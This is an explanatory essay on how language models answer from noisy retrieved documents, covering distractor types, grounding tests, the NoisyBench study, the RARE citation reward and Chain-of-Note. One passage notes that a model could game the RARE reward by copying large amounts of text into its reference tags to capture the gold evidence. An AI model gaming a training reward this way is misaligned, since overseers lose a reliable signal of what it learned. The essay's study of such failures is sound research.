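# Checking Retrieved Evidence Before Answering: Can It Reduce Language-Model Errors Under Noise Without Ungrounded Reasoning?

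## Retrieved documents, noise, and what it means to check them first

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents, such as a company's files, court records, or the web, and copies the passages it finds into a language model's prompt before the model answers. Without retrieval, the model relies on parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and is limited to what the training data covered. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of many Google search pages, use RAG.

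A search returns useful passages along with some that are off topic, some that are out of date, and a few that are false. All of them are in the prompt when the model answers. Engineers can try to clean up the search, and they can also make the model check the passages before it answers. This checking might reduce errors, but it might also give the model more room to draw conclusions that the passages don't support.

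### From question to answer

Basic RAG runs in one direction, from question to retrieval to answer. A program called the retriever turns the user's question into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares it with similar lists for every passage in the collection, and picks the closest passages, for instance ten. These passages, called the retrieved context, go into the prompt with the question, and the model then writes an answer. Closeness mostly reflects topic, so the retriever may pick passages that don't contain the answer.

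*SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of RAG systems, points out that in standard RAG the search ends before any reasoning starts, so the model can't stop halfway and ask for a page it lacks. "Agentic" versions let the model decide when to search, read the results, reword its query and search again. This can recover a missing passage, but it also gives bad passages more chances to get in, and an error in an early round can misdirect later ones.

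An invented example will make the rest easier to follow. Neither the bridge nor the towns exist. A user asks in what year the Tessary Bridge in Port Venn opened, and the search returns five passages:

- Passage A, from the town engineer's report for 1934: the Tessary Bridge in Port Venn opened to traffic on 12 May 1934.
- Passage B, from a county guidebook: the Tessary Bridge in Lower Hollin opened in 1911.
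- Passage C, from a newspaper of 1931: Port Venn's new Tessary Bridge will open in 1932.
- Passage D, from the website of a swimming pool: the pool opens at seven every day of the year.
- Passage E, from a travel blog: Port Venn's Tessary Bridge opened in 1926.

The right answer is 1934. Passage A is the gold evidence, the text with the information needed to answer correctly. The other four passages are noise, so the noise ratio (the share of passages that are not gold evidence) is 80%.

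### Five ways for the passages to be bad

*LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) defines noise as any retrieved content that uses up the model's budget of text, time or attention without helping, or that misleads the model. This definition covers problems that have little in common, and each needs its own kind of check.

The swimming pool page is a random distractor, meaning a passage that is off-topic and doesn't help. Asking "is this about the bridge?" is enough to rule it out. Capable models mostly do this without help. *Noise-Robust Abstractive Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025), which studied models that shorten passages before another model answers from them, found that irrelevant documents did little harm to the stronger ones. *MUDDLE* (2026), a test of document understanding, cites earlier work in which some off-topic documents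 improved the answers.

Passage B is harder because the topic question doesn't rule it out. It is about a Tessary Bridge and gives an opening year. Researchers call such a passage a hard negative, meaning a distractor that closely resembles the question or the gold evidence. The term comes from the training of search systems, where engineers deliberately collect near misses so that the retriever learns to distinguish them from correct results. The check here is whether the passage is about the right bridge, company or financial year. *NOVA* (2026), a study of how confident models should be when their documents are noisy, sorts near misses into passages that share the question's entity, its type of relationship or only its general theme. The bridge in Lower Hollin is a very close near miss because it shares a name with the right entity.

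Passage C concerns the right bridge and was accurate in 1931, but the opening was then delayed by two years. To catch an outdated passage, the model has to check when it was written and whether anything later replaced it, which requires a date that is often missing. Dai and colleagues describe how software that cuts documents into snippets can remove the surrounding context, including the period for which a statement was true. A snippet of the 1931 article without its date would be much more misleading than the full article.

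Passage E passes all of these checks because it concerns the right bridge, describes an opening that has already happened, and answers the question directly. Yet it is a false document, meaning that it states a wrong answer, and nothing in the passage reveals the error. The model could catch the error only by comparing the passage with another document, with what it knows about travel blogs and engineers' reports, or with its own memory of the fact.

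Finally, the gold evidence may be missing, as it would be if the search had returned B, C, D and E without A. Because the fault is in the set of passages, a model can inspect each one correctly and still overlook it. The model has to check whether the passages together contain enough to answer the question. Skipping this check can leave a model worse off than having no documents. In a small test by Dai and colleagues, an old model (LLaMA-2-7B-Chat) answered 8.0% of questions correctly from pure noise and 23.6% with no passages.

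### Checking, reconciling, binding

"Verification" can mean several things a model might do with these passages, and it helps to separate them because each can fail on its own.

Checking means judging whether a passage is relevant to the question and exactly what it states. Reconciling means settling disagreements between passages. Binding means allowing only answers that identified text supports.

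The bridge passages appear to give four different years: 1934, 1911, 1932 and 1926. Checking removes two of them without weighing sources, because 1911 belongs to another bridge and 1932 was a forecast, which can't contradict a later record of what happened. That leaves only the conflict between A and E for reconciling to settle. It is reasonable to prefer A because an engineer's report from the year in question is closer to the event than a travel blog. Binding then ties the answer, 1934, to the sentence in passage A. If no sentence supports an answer, binding should make the model abstain from answering.

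The order of these steps matters because a model that reconciles without checking first might average the years, take the most recent or count votes, in each case using two numbers that should have been excluded. A model that binds without reconciling can tie its answer to passage E as firmly as to passage A.

Working systems already include all these kinds of instruction. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a test in which AI agents answer questions from an archive of scanned US Treasury documents, gives every agent the same written rules. To reconcile documents that report the same figure, agents must use the latest revision, unless the question names a date or a document. To bind answers to the evidence, the prompt says, "Ground every figure you use in what the documents contain." For missing evidence, it says, "If the corpus does not contain the answer, say so." The rule about revisions comes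 from an earlier test on Treasury documents, *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), whose prompt told agents that they must always provide an answer. That instruction left them no permitted way to report that the evidence was missing. Models may not follow the rules in a prompt, so experiments must test whether they do.

*The SMeL Test* (2025), a test of media literacy in language models, gives a reason to doubt that they always do. All the models it tested could correctly identify the better sources, but they did not consistently act on those judgements. A model may therefore rank the engineer's report above the blog when asked, and still answer 1926. This inconsistency was considerably smaller, and in some cases absent, in "reasoning" models, which write out their thinking before they answer.

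### Before, during or after the answer

All of this can happen at several points between the question and the moment the user reads a reply.

Checking can begin before the model sees any documents. The operators of the collection can attach dates and publishers to documents, delete duplicates and filter the search results. After the model receives the prompt but before it answers, it can write a note on each passage, list the facts it will use, or decide that the evidence is insufficient. While the model is answering, a system can interrupt it mid-sentence to check the year against passage A, for example, or to run another search. Once the answer is complete, a second pass can split it into claims, compare each one with its citation, and correct or withdraw the claims that fail.

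Pre-generation verification means checking the evidence before the model commits to a final answer. The name is slightly misleading because the model may already have generated notes or a draft, but the check still counts if the answer can change.

Early and late checks each have advantages. A late check tests a definite claim, and "did it open in 1926?" is a narrower question than "what in these five passages matters?" But by then the answer already contains the wrong year, and the check has to overturn it. An early check happens before the model has settled on an answer, and it can reveal that passages A and E disagree. A late check may miss that disagreement if it looks up only the passage the answer cites, because passage E does support 1926. However, checking early adds text before every answer, including the easy ones, and that text can itself contain errors.

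### Two tests for grounded verification

Opinions differ on the extra text a model produces when it reasons at length before answering. This reasoning trace is not necessarily checking. Much of it is free-form reasoning, which may mix evidence, parametric knowledge and guesses without marking which is which. Grounded verification is narrower because each step points to text in the prompt, and someone can test the step against that text.

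Two tests separate them. In the tracing test, a reader tries to follow each step back to words in the prompt. In the editing test, someone changes those words and checks whether the answer changes. If they replace 1934 with 1941 in passage A and rerun the model, an answer based on passage A should change to 1941. If the answer stays at 1934, the model cited passage A but got the year from somewhere else, perhaps from memory.

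The editing test is necessary because models can pass the tracing test without using the information they cite or can retrieve. Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, kept the information about a company fixed and varied only the amount of unrelated text around it, from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). With enough unrelated text, a disclosed risk no longer had any measurable effect on the models' investment judgements, even though the models could still retrieve the disclosure accurately when asked. This happened to more capable models too, but only with more unrelated text. Placing a short, structured restatement right next to the decision restored the disclosure's influence, and such a restatement is in effect one kind of pre-generation check.

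*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) adapts the editing test to written documents. It removes one retrieved passage at a time, generates the answer again and measures how much the wording and citations change. Its worked example asks whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The citations matched the gold evidence, yet removing one of the cited passages had only a weak effect, while removing any of seven uncited passages changed the output. The count of seven is somewhat doubtful because the method sets its threshold near the median influence for each question, so it labels about half the passages influential almost regardless of their actual effect. It also counts mere rewording as change, and the model was small (Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct). Still, the example shows why correct citations are not enough to establish which passages influenced an answer.

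Deleting passages one at a time can also miss what an answer depends on. If two passages both give the year 1934, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, even though the answer depends on the pair. Changing the year in both would reveal the dependence. A citation can also affect an answer and still be wrong. *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (2026), which tests small models that answer questions about videos, blacks out the regions a model cited to see whether the answer depends on them. It separately checks whether those regions match the model's description, using a separate object detector.

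An answer can pass both tests and still be false. An answer of 1926, quoted from passage E, is grounded because a reader can find the sentence, and the answer would have been 1927 if the blog had given that year. An answer can also be true but ungrounded. If the search returned nothing useful, a model might still recall the correct year, 1934, from its training, but a user who has only the passages can't distinguish that answer from a lucky guess. Grounding lets a reader inspect the basis for an answer, but the reader still has to find any error.

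### How each approach can miss the bridge's opening year

Suppose first that the model answers directly and outputs only "1911" or "1926". The error could have come from the namesake, the blog or training, but the output doesn't show which, just as a correct "1934" wouldn't show where it came from.

Free-form reasoning gives the reader more text to check, but it can sound careful even when the model starts from the passages and guesses the rest. For example, a model might reason that the newspaper expected the bridge in 1932, large bridges usually finish about a year late, and the blog's 1926 is probably the start of construction, so the bridge opened in 1933. No passage mentions the start of construction or supports the claim about usual delays, and 1933 appears in none of the five documents.

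A grounded procedure would have blocked that answer, because nothing in the prompt supports 1933, but it can fail in other ways. It can quote passage B word for word and miss the words "in Lower Hollin". It can settle the conflict between A and E by counting sources, which fails if three other websites copy the blog. It can decline to answer because A and E disagree, even though the evidence is sufficient. If passage A is missing, a strict rule that every answer needs a supporting sentence leads to the date in passage E, the only remaining text that says when Port Venn's bridge opened.

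When A and E conflict, the reason for preferring an engineer's report to a travel blog comes from general knowledge about sources, which is parametric knowledge, and isn't written in either passage. A rule that banned every step without a quotation would ban this one too. A workable procedure probably has to allow such knowledge and label it, so that a reader can see which steps rest on the documents and which on the model.

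### The problem outside invented examples

The largest measurement of weak binding in a public product is *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026). Petrova (2026) reported its figure of one unverified claim in nine for the news site PsyPost in November 2026, in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States and collected 7,583 overviews. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into single factual claims and compared each claim with the full text of the pages that the overview cited. Human annotators checked a sample of 100 of these verdicts and agreed with 98.

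Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked support. For 7.0% of all claims, no cited page mentioned the point, which is a failure to bind. One overview, for instance, stated that Coachella tickets were available on AXS, a seller that none of its sources mentioned. Another 2.7% contradicted a cited page. One overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, while its source described a loop around the Moon without entering orbit. For the remaining 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other, such as on whether a film came out in 2023 or 2024, and the overview gave only one version. Because overviews averaged about 13 claims each, some 58% had at least one unsupported claim. Source quality and support for the claims were largely independent, so better sources did not solve the problem.

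The 11.0% is best read as an upper estimate. The researchers did not collect text from social media and video sites. If those sites supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages also changed between the time Google wrote an overview and the time the researchers fetched its sources, so some accurate forecasts counted as errors. The researchers checked whether sources supported the claims, not whether the claims were true, so an overview that accurately repeated a false page would have passed.

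A much smaller test comes closer to the bridge example. Seekr, a company that sells AI software, published it in November 2026, and *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026) reports the results. Seekr put 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements to two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. With only the correct statement in the prompt, Llama answered 95.0% correctly and Qwen 92.5%. Seekr then kept the correct statement and added similar ones from other years, a clear example of hard negatives. Llama's accuracy fell to 85.0% and Qwen's to 87.5%. When the models had to rely on a search across all the statements, Llama got 37.1% of the questions it answered right, and Qwen 30.4%.

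Only the middle result bears on checking, since the right document was in the prompt and the models still went wrong more often. The evidence is thin, however. On 80 questions, the drop amounts to eight questions for Llama and four for Qwen, and both models date from 2024. Seekr also has a commercial interest. The study recommends looking at which sources influenced a response, and *Context attribution*, a page of Seekr's product documentation, describes a feature for identifying them. But academic work describes the same hazard. Mansouri, Saad and colleagues warn in *FinRank*, a benchmark built on company filings, that even a numerically correct answer can rest on the wrong company, period or section, because similar facts recur throughout such documents.

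According to Sugue, most of the collapse in Seekr's full search came from picking the wrong record. A check inside the prompt can't correct that choice. At best, the model detects that the required statement is missing and can then search again or decline to answer.

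## How reasoning models lose accuracy in noisy context, and a reward for citing the right source

Seekr's test used one kind of distractor and two models from 2024. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models from 2025 with three kinds of distractor across eleven datasets, in a test they call NoisyBench. They then trained three of the models to copy out the useful text before answering, a form of pre-generation verification, and compared this training with remedies that need fewer resources.

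### Eleven datasets, four conditions

Only three of the datasets test answering from documents. SealQA pairs hard questions with noisy search results, while MultihopRAG and Musique require facts from several passages. The other eight need no retrieved documents, so every passage added to them is noise. They cover logic puzzles, contest mathematics, graduate science, a model's self-awareness, its survival instinct, social bias (BBQ), and two customer-service tasks with tools, one for a shop and one for an airline.

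Each question appears in four conditions: no distractor, random documents, random chat history, and hard negatives. Each condition has 2,766 examples. For every question, Lee and colleagues drew 100 random documents from another question-answering dataset and 20 unrelated conversations from a collection of chatbot logs. The retrieval datasets already include hard negatives. For most of the other datasets, Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote text that echoes the question but has no bearing on the answer, and the researchers used further prompts to check that the text neither changed the answer nor gave it away.

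One BBQ question describes store security staff talking to a Latino bartender and a Caucasian psychologist, and asks which one was not involved in theft. The question does not contain enough information to tell, so the correct answer is that it is unknown. The hard negative opens with the same sentence, then describes an expensive listening device that vanished from a display case.

Most scores are "pass@k", where the model answers each question k times and gets credit if at least one answer is right. Lee and colleagues set k to eight when the original dataset didn't specify a number. A user normally sees only one answer, so these scores overstate accuracy in everyday use. The customer-service tasks are scored more strictly, because all k attempts must succeed.

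### Every model lost accuracy

These are the averages over all eleven datasets:

| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random chat | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
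| Qwen3-4B | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

Hard negatives did the most damage to every model. Gemini-2.5-Pro had the best score without noise and dropped below gpt-oss-120b with hard negatives.

The averages are harmonic means, which divide the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals:

H = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

For scores of 80 and 20, the ordinary mean is 50 and the harmonic mean is 32. Low scores weigh heavily in the harmonic mean, and one score near zero brings it close to zero whatever the others are.

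Lee and colleagues report losses of up to 80% in "state-of-the-art" models, but the 80% loss is from one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. With hard negatives, its score on the shop's customer-service job fell from an already poor 10.2 to 0.8. The reciprocal of that 0.8 makes up about 70% of the sum used to compute the harmonic mean. An ordinary mean gives smaller but still large losses of about 45% for this model (from 48.5 to 26.8) and 29%, instead of 38%, for Gemini-2.5-Pro.

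The effect of noise varies widely across the retrieval datasets. With random documents, Gemini-2.5-Pro lost no more than three points on any of them. Hard negatives cut its score from 84.0 to 33.0 on MultihopRAG and from 87.3 to 37.4 on Musique, but only from 65.6 to 64.0 on SealQA. gpt-oss-120b showed almost the reverse pattern, falling from 77.0 to 72.4 on MultihopRAG and from 60.4 to 37.6 on SealQA. A model's overall average is therefore a poor predictor of how it will perform on a particular collection of documents.

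Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were more robust to noise, but the versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters did about equally well. Giving models tools such as a retriever and a calculator raised scores on clean questions but lowered scores in all three noisy conditions. Lee and colleagues think that agents rely too heavily on tool outputs and carry early mistakes into later steps.

The paper's claim that random text alone can undo a model's alignment needs correcting. The paper cites Gemini-2.5-Pro's fall on BBQ from 94.0 to 60.5, but its results list the 60.5 under hard negatives. With random documents, the model scored 90.0.

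### Tests of newer models

The published NoisyBench scores stop at models from 2025. Related tests cover newer models, and irrelevant text lowers the accuracy of some of them only slightly. *QMFOL* (2026) adds up to 20 distracting rules to logic problems. Gemini-3.1-Pro's accuracy fell from 99.65% without them to 98.78% with all 20, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 85.94% to 76.56%. A control experiment indicated that most of the decline came from the rules themselves and little from the extra length.

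Open models vary just as much. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) kept a deduction at four steps while adding irrelevant rules. Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b still made no errors with 128 irrelevant rules, whereas DeepSeek-R1-14B's accuracy fell to 65% with 64. Models tuned for reasoning did not do consistently better than ordinary ones. *GraphNIAH* (2026), a test of reasoning about graphs inside very long prompts, found no clear difference between kinds of filler such as essays, code and Wikipedia text for GPT-5.6-Luna or Gemini-3.8-Flash. However, such filler is closer to NoisyBench's random documents than to its hard negatives.

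In *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026), Gemini-3.1-Pro on a low reasoning setting answered 83.1% of medical questions correctly, but only 32.6% when given focused misleading context. A model that ignores 20 useless rules can evidently still be misled by one authoritative false premise, so resistance to distractors is weak evidence of resistance to false documents.

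### Longer reasoning and wrong answers

Lee and colleagues also measured how closely each distractor resembled its question and sorted the pairs into five groups by similarity. On the four datasets they examined, including Musique, accuracy fell and reasoning traces grew longer as similarity rose. Longer distractors did not lead to longer outputs (the correlation was −0.115), so the amount of text doesn't explain the longer traces. Lee and colleagues infer that the models use the extra tokens to examine passages that only look relevant. That seems plausible, but the five groups mix all three kinds of distractor, so the most similar group probably contains mostly hard negatives and the least similar mostly random text. These two kinds of distractor differ in more than their similarity to the question.

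A near-miss passage could cause both the long reasoning and the wrong answer, so these results don't show that long reasoning causes the errors. Lee and colleagues more or less conclude that it does, writing that more reasoning tokens amid distractors "often leads to performance degradation". But suppose a model reads that the Tessary Bridge in Lower Hollin opened in 1911, writes several paragraphs about whether Lower Hollin might be part of Port Venn, and answers 1911. If stopped earlier, it might only have given the same wrong answer sooner.

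A second analysis partly controls for question difficulty. For each question, Lee and colleagues generated five answers, ranked them by length and compared accuracy across the ranks. Every question contributes one answer to each rank, so hard questions can't be overrepresented among the long answers. Without distractors, longer answers were less accurate on two datasets and more accurate on two, including Musique. With hard negatives, longer answers were less accurate on all four.

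This is better evidence, but it still compares runs that turned out long with runs that turned out short. One run may find the gold evidence at once and finish, while another gets stuck on the near miss and keeps going, in which case the confusion causes the extra length.

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, show how misleading this kind of comparison can be. They studied reasoning on mathematics problems, without retrieved documents. Researchers often plot accuracy among the runs that are still going after a given number of tokens, such as 2,000 or 4,000, and the curve often falls. If three of four runs have a correct answer and two of those three finish, accuracy among the remaining two runs is 50%, down from 75%, although no answer has changed.

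Zhou and colleagues split the fall exactly into two parts:

change in accuracy among running traces = change in the answers of traces that keep running + change in which traces are running

For a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, accuracy among traces still running fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The traces that kept running improved by 8.5 points, but those that finished early were disproportionately correct, and removing them from the average lowered it by 16.8 points. In all six models tested, wherever accuracy fell, it fell because of this change in which traces remained.

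To measure the harm directly, they also took 379 points where the small model already had a correct answer and let it continue reasoning four times from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, but the harm was concentrated in a few problems, since the model kept the right answer all four times at 348 of the points.

Another of their experiments resembles giving a model a false document. At 90 such points in the reasoning, they inserted a sentence that announced an error and supplied a wrong answer. The model was right in 32.2% of cases when made to answer immediately and 93.6% when allowed to continue, compared with 94.4% without the false sentence. Longer reasoning repaired the error here, but it may not do so with retrieved documents, because a model can redo a sum but can't calculate the year a bridge opened.

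Testing whether reasoning length itself affects accuracy requires changing the length while keeping everything else constant. The results differ by task and by model. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks, including counting problems with distractors, on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In the medical test, more reasoning effort reduced the success rate of focused misleading context from 39.6% to 36.1% for GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also improved a little. But for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, moving to medium effort raised the misleading context's success rate from 37.5% to 54.0%, although the model's accuracy on clean questions improved. *SealQA*, the source of one of NoisyBench's retrieval datasets, found no reliable gain from more computation in GPT-5 and OpenAI's o-series models.

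Reasoning can also be longer on harder questions without its length affecting accuracy. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), which tests judgement in long projects and involves no retrieval, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna wrote most on the questions they most often got wrong. Moving from the lowest to the highest effort setting changed their accuracy by only −0.2 and +2.2 points, respectively. In *ThinknCheck* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model checking claims against documents was most accurate when its reasoning was of medium length. However, its longest traces were for harder claims that needed more evidence, and the paper warns against treating length as the cause.

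Lee and colleagues' last piece of evidence concerns attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. On arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant figures, Qwen3-4B gave distractor tokens more attention when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. The test used one small model and no retrieved documents. The result is also another correlation, and they acknowledge that a model may attend to a distractor in order to reject it.

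This evidence supports the claim that hard negatives lower accuracy and that long traces are a warning sign when hard negatives are present. It doesn't support shortening reasoning as a general remedy. How the model uses the extra tokens probably matters more than their number, and the training method in the same paper tries to change how the model uses them.

### A reward for finding the right text

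Lee and colleagues' method, the Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE), uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at a task and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Each prompt in the training data, NoisyInstruct, contains a question and may also include a distractor, a "hint" or both. Hints are short encyclopedia-style texts that help with the question but never contain its answer.

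Training then goes as follows:

1. The model reads the prompt and reasons about it. Inside a pair of reference tags, it copies or paraphrases whatever text it considers helpful.
2. A second language model, the judge, compares the tagged text with the gold reference, which is the text known to be useful. It gives one point for a match and nothing otherwise.
3. The model's final answer earns its own reward if it is correct.
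4. The training program combines the rewards, compares three attempts at the same prompt, and adjusts the model towards the better ones.

With the bridge passages, a model would earn the reference point for copying the engineer's sentence into the tags, but not for copying the guidebook's sentence about Lower Hollin. A reward for the answer alone doesn't depend on which sentence the model copies, so a model that had learned 1934 in training would get the full reward without using passage A.

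*LongRLVR* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why rewarding only the final answer teaches evidence selection slowly. If a question needs several passages together, choosing one of them increases the expected reward only when the model has also chosen most of the others. If the answer needs four passages and the model picks each independently with a one in ten chance, it will pick the other three together about once in a thousand attempts, so it gets almost no signal that the fourth was a good choice. Rewarding each correct choice separately provides that signal even when the model misses the other passages.

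### How much RARE adds

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and the 8B DeepSeek model with RARE plus the answer reward. They compared this training with a prompt designed for working with documents, with fine-tuning on worked examples, and with the answer reward alone ("outcome-only").

With hard negatives, the prompt raised Qwen3-4B's overall average from 24.6 to 25.0. Fine-tuning lowered it to 16.7, outcome-only training raised it to 31.5, and adding RARE brought it to 33.4. Most of the improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning. With hard negatives, RARE added about two points to outcome-only training for each of the three models. It also scored higher than outcome-only training in the other two noisy conditions, though by only 0.2 points for Qwen3-30B with random chat.

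Fine-tuning failed even though its examples also taught the model to write out the reference, so imitating the format was evidently not enough. Lee and colleagues blame catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites older skills. But training doesn't always fail. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues found that training on arithmetic problems with strong distractors improved performance, even on problems unlike the training set. On NoisyBench, three methods that rewrite the prompt or keep notes for later questions also brought no noticeable gain.

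The largest gain in *Lost in the Noise*'s training results for Qwen3-4B is a misprint or a miscalculation. With random documents, the model's average score is listed as rising from 35.7 to 55.5 under RARE, an improvement of 55.4%. That average is supposed to be a harmonic mean, which can never exceed the ordinary mean, but the ordinary mean of the eleven scores in that row is only 51.0. Their harmonic mean is about 44.7, an improvement of 25%. The paper later appeared in the listings of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with a new subtitle and the same claims in its abstract. No corrected table seems to have followed.

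The inconsistent baseline is a more serious problem. Lee and colleagues report two averages for the untrained Qwen3-4B with random documents, 45.2 in the main NoisyBench results and 35.7 as the baseline for training. The same model's contest mathematics score is 60.0 in one set of results and 18.7 in the other. They don't explain the differences. The trained model averages 44.7, which is no improvement over 45.2. The two baselines also differ for Qwen3-30B and match only for the 8B model.

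For a system that answers from documents, the three retrieval datasets matter more than the overall average. These are the ordinary means of their scores:

| Model and distractor | Untrained | Prompt | Fine-tuning | Outcome-only | Outcome and RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, random documents | 58.2 | 58.9 | 34.2 | 53.4 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, hard negatives | 26.5 | 27.7 | 18.4 | 27.4 | 29.7 |
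| DeepSeek 8B, random documents | 49.4 | 48.4 | 41.7 | 49.9 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek 8B, hard negatives | 18.4 | 17.1 | 16.5 | 36.1 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-30B, random documents | 56.4 | 59.1 | 30.5 | 59.8 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, hard negatives | 48.3 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 51.4 | 53.2 |

For Qwen3-4B with random documents, RARE lowered scores on SealQA from 40.3 to 37.6 and on MultihopRAG from 73.8 to 72.4, but raised them on Musique from 60.4 to 63.2. So the large overall gain in that condition came from other tasks, especially the logic puzzles, where the score rose from 20.3 to 33.4. With hard negatives, all three retrieval scores rose by three points or slightly more.

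On the 8B model, the only one with consistent baselines, RARE did worse than outcome-only training on all three retrieval datasets with hard negatives. Both did far better than no training. For Qwen3-30B, using the prompt without training came within half a point of RARE with hard negatives. The results table has no error margins, so differences this small could be due to chance.

RARE is therefore a promising idea, but the evidence that it helps with retrieval in particular is weak. The training material may be part of the reason. Its hints explain a method or supply background, whereas gold evidence in question answering often states the answer outright. The training prompts were also limited to 4,096 tokens, while most NoisyBench distractors exceed 12,000.

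A model might also exploit the reward by copying a great deal of text into the tags to capture the gold reference, unless the judge penalizes the excess. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) discourages this by rewarding overlap between the reasoning trace and the gold evidence and penalizing overlap with distractors. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) includes a comparison method that scores the passages a model keeps by F1, which falls both when the model misses gold evidence and when it keeps extra passages.

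These rewards all require someone to label the gold evidence in advance, which is feasible for training data but not for live questions. After training, no judge checks the tags, so the user has to rely on what the model learned. A reader can still trace a tagged quotation back to the prompt, but the answer may not depend on that quotation, because RARE rewards the right reference and the right answer separately. During training, Lee and colleagues saw fewer traces that followed distractors, but they did not report editing the quoted text to see whether the answer changed.

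## Writing notes on each passage before answering

RARE rewards a model for copying out the useful text. In an older form of pre-generation verification, the model writes a short note on every passage, including the useless ones, before answering. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Chain-of-Note* with a small model of the time. Two later systems use reinforcement learning to improve the notes, and one of them also has the model reason before it extracts anything.

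### How Chain-of-Note works

The model receives a question and five Wikipedia passages. Its instructions tell it to summarise the key points in notes, discuss whether the passages are relevant, and then answer. The answer can come from three places:

- If a passage answers the question, the model uses that passage.
- If the passages only supply context, the model combines them with its parametric knowledge.
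- If the passages are irrelevant, the model answers from parametric knowledge alone, or writes "unknown" if it has none.

For the bridge question, good notes might look like this:

- Passage A: the town engineer's report for 1934 records that the Tessary Bridge in Port Venn opened on 12 May 1934. Relevant, and answers the question.
- Passage B: gives 1911 for a Tessary Bridge in Lower Hollin. Different bridge, not relevant.
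- Passage C: a newspaper of 1931 expects an opening in 1932. Right bridge, but only a forecast.
- Passage D: about a swimming pool. Not relevant.
- Passage E: a travel blog gives 1926 for the right bridge. Relevant, but disagrees with A.
- Answer: 1934, from passage A.

One of the paper's examples resembles passage C. The question was when the United States last hosted the Summer Olympics. An ordinary model answered 2016 because a passage described Chicago's bid for that year. The note-taking model wrote that the passage didn't mention whether the bid had succeeded, and correctly answered 1996.

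The notes on A and E are harder to act on. Yu and colleagues argue that notes help a model resolve contradictions, but their instructions contain no rule for choosing between two relevant passages. Their noise tests used irrelevant passages rather than false ones.

Yu and colleagues taught the method to LLaMa-2 7B using 10,000 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia. An OpenAI model wrote the notes (ChatGPT in the first version of the paper, GPT-4 in a later one), and LLaMa-2 learned to reproduce them. Notes are much longer than answers, so a model that learns equally from every word mostly learns to write notes. To correct for this, they counted only errors in the answer in half of the training steps. For comparison, they trained one model to answer directly from the passages and another to answer without passages.

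### When every passage is noise

The tests used Natural Questions, TriviaQA (trivia questions) and WebQuestions (questions from Google's search suggestions). The score is exact match (EM), the share of answers identical to a reference answer after minor normalisation. For the noise tests, Yu and colleagues kept only questions for which the search had found relevant passages, then mixed these with the highest-ranked irrelevant ones. The noise therefore consisted largely of hard negatives. These are the averages over the three datasets:

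| Noise ratio | Direct answer | With notes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.9 | 67.7 | 2.7 |
| 20% | 63.0 | 65.7 | 2.8 |
| 40% | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.1 |
| 60% | 59.0 | 61.2 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 54.5 | 57.7 | 3.2 |
| 100% | 39.7 | 47.7 | 7.9 |

The paper's main result is that taking notes raised the score by 7.9 points when every retrieved passage was noise. However, the model that received no passages scored 50.3 on the same questions and beat the note-taking model on all three datasets. Useless passages lowered the direct model's score by 10.6 points, and notes recovered about three quarters of that loss.

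Checking can't supply a fact that the passages lack. When all the passages are noise, a perfect check would leave the model to answer from what it already knew, and these notes fell short of that. The model was instructed to disregard the passages if none was relevant, but they stayed in the prompt with the notes about them. Deleting them might have worked better, if there were a way to recognise that all five were useless.

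Some of the 7.9-point gain probably has little to do with noise, because notes also added 2.7 points when every passage was relevant. This may be because the note-taking model learned from a much stronger model's explanations, while the direct model learned only from short answers.

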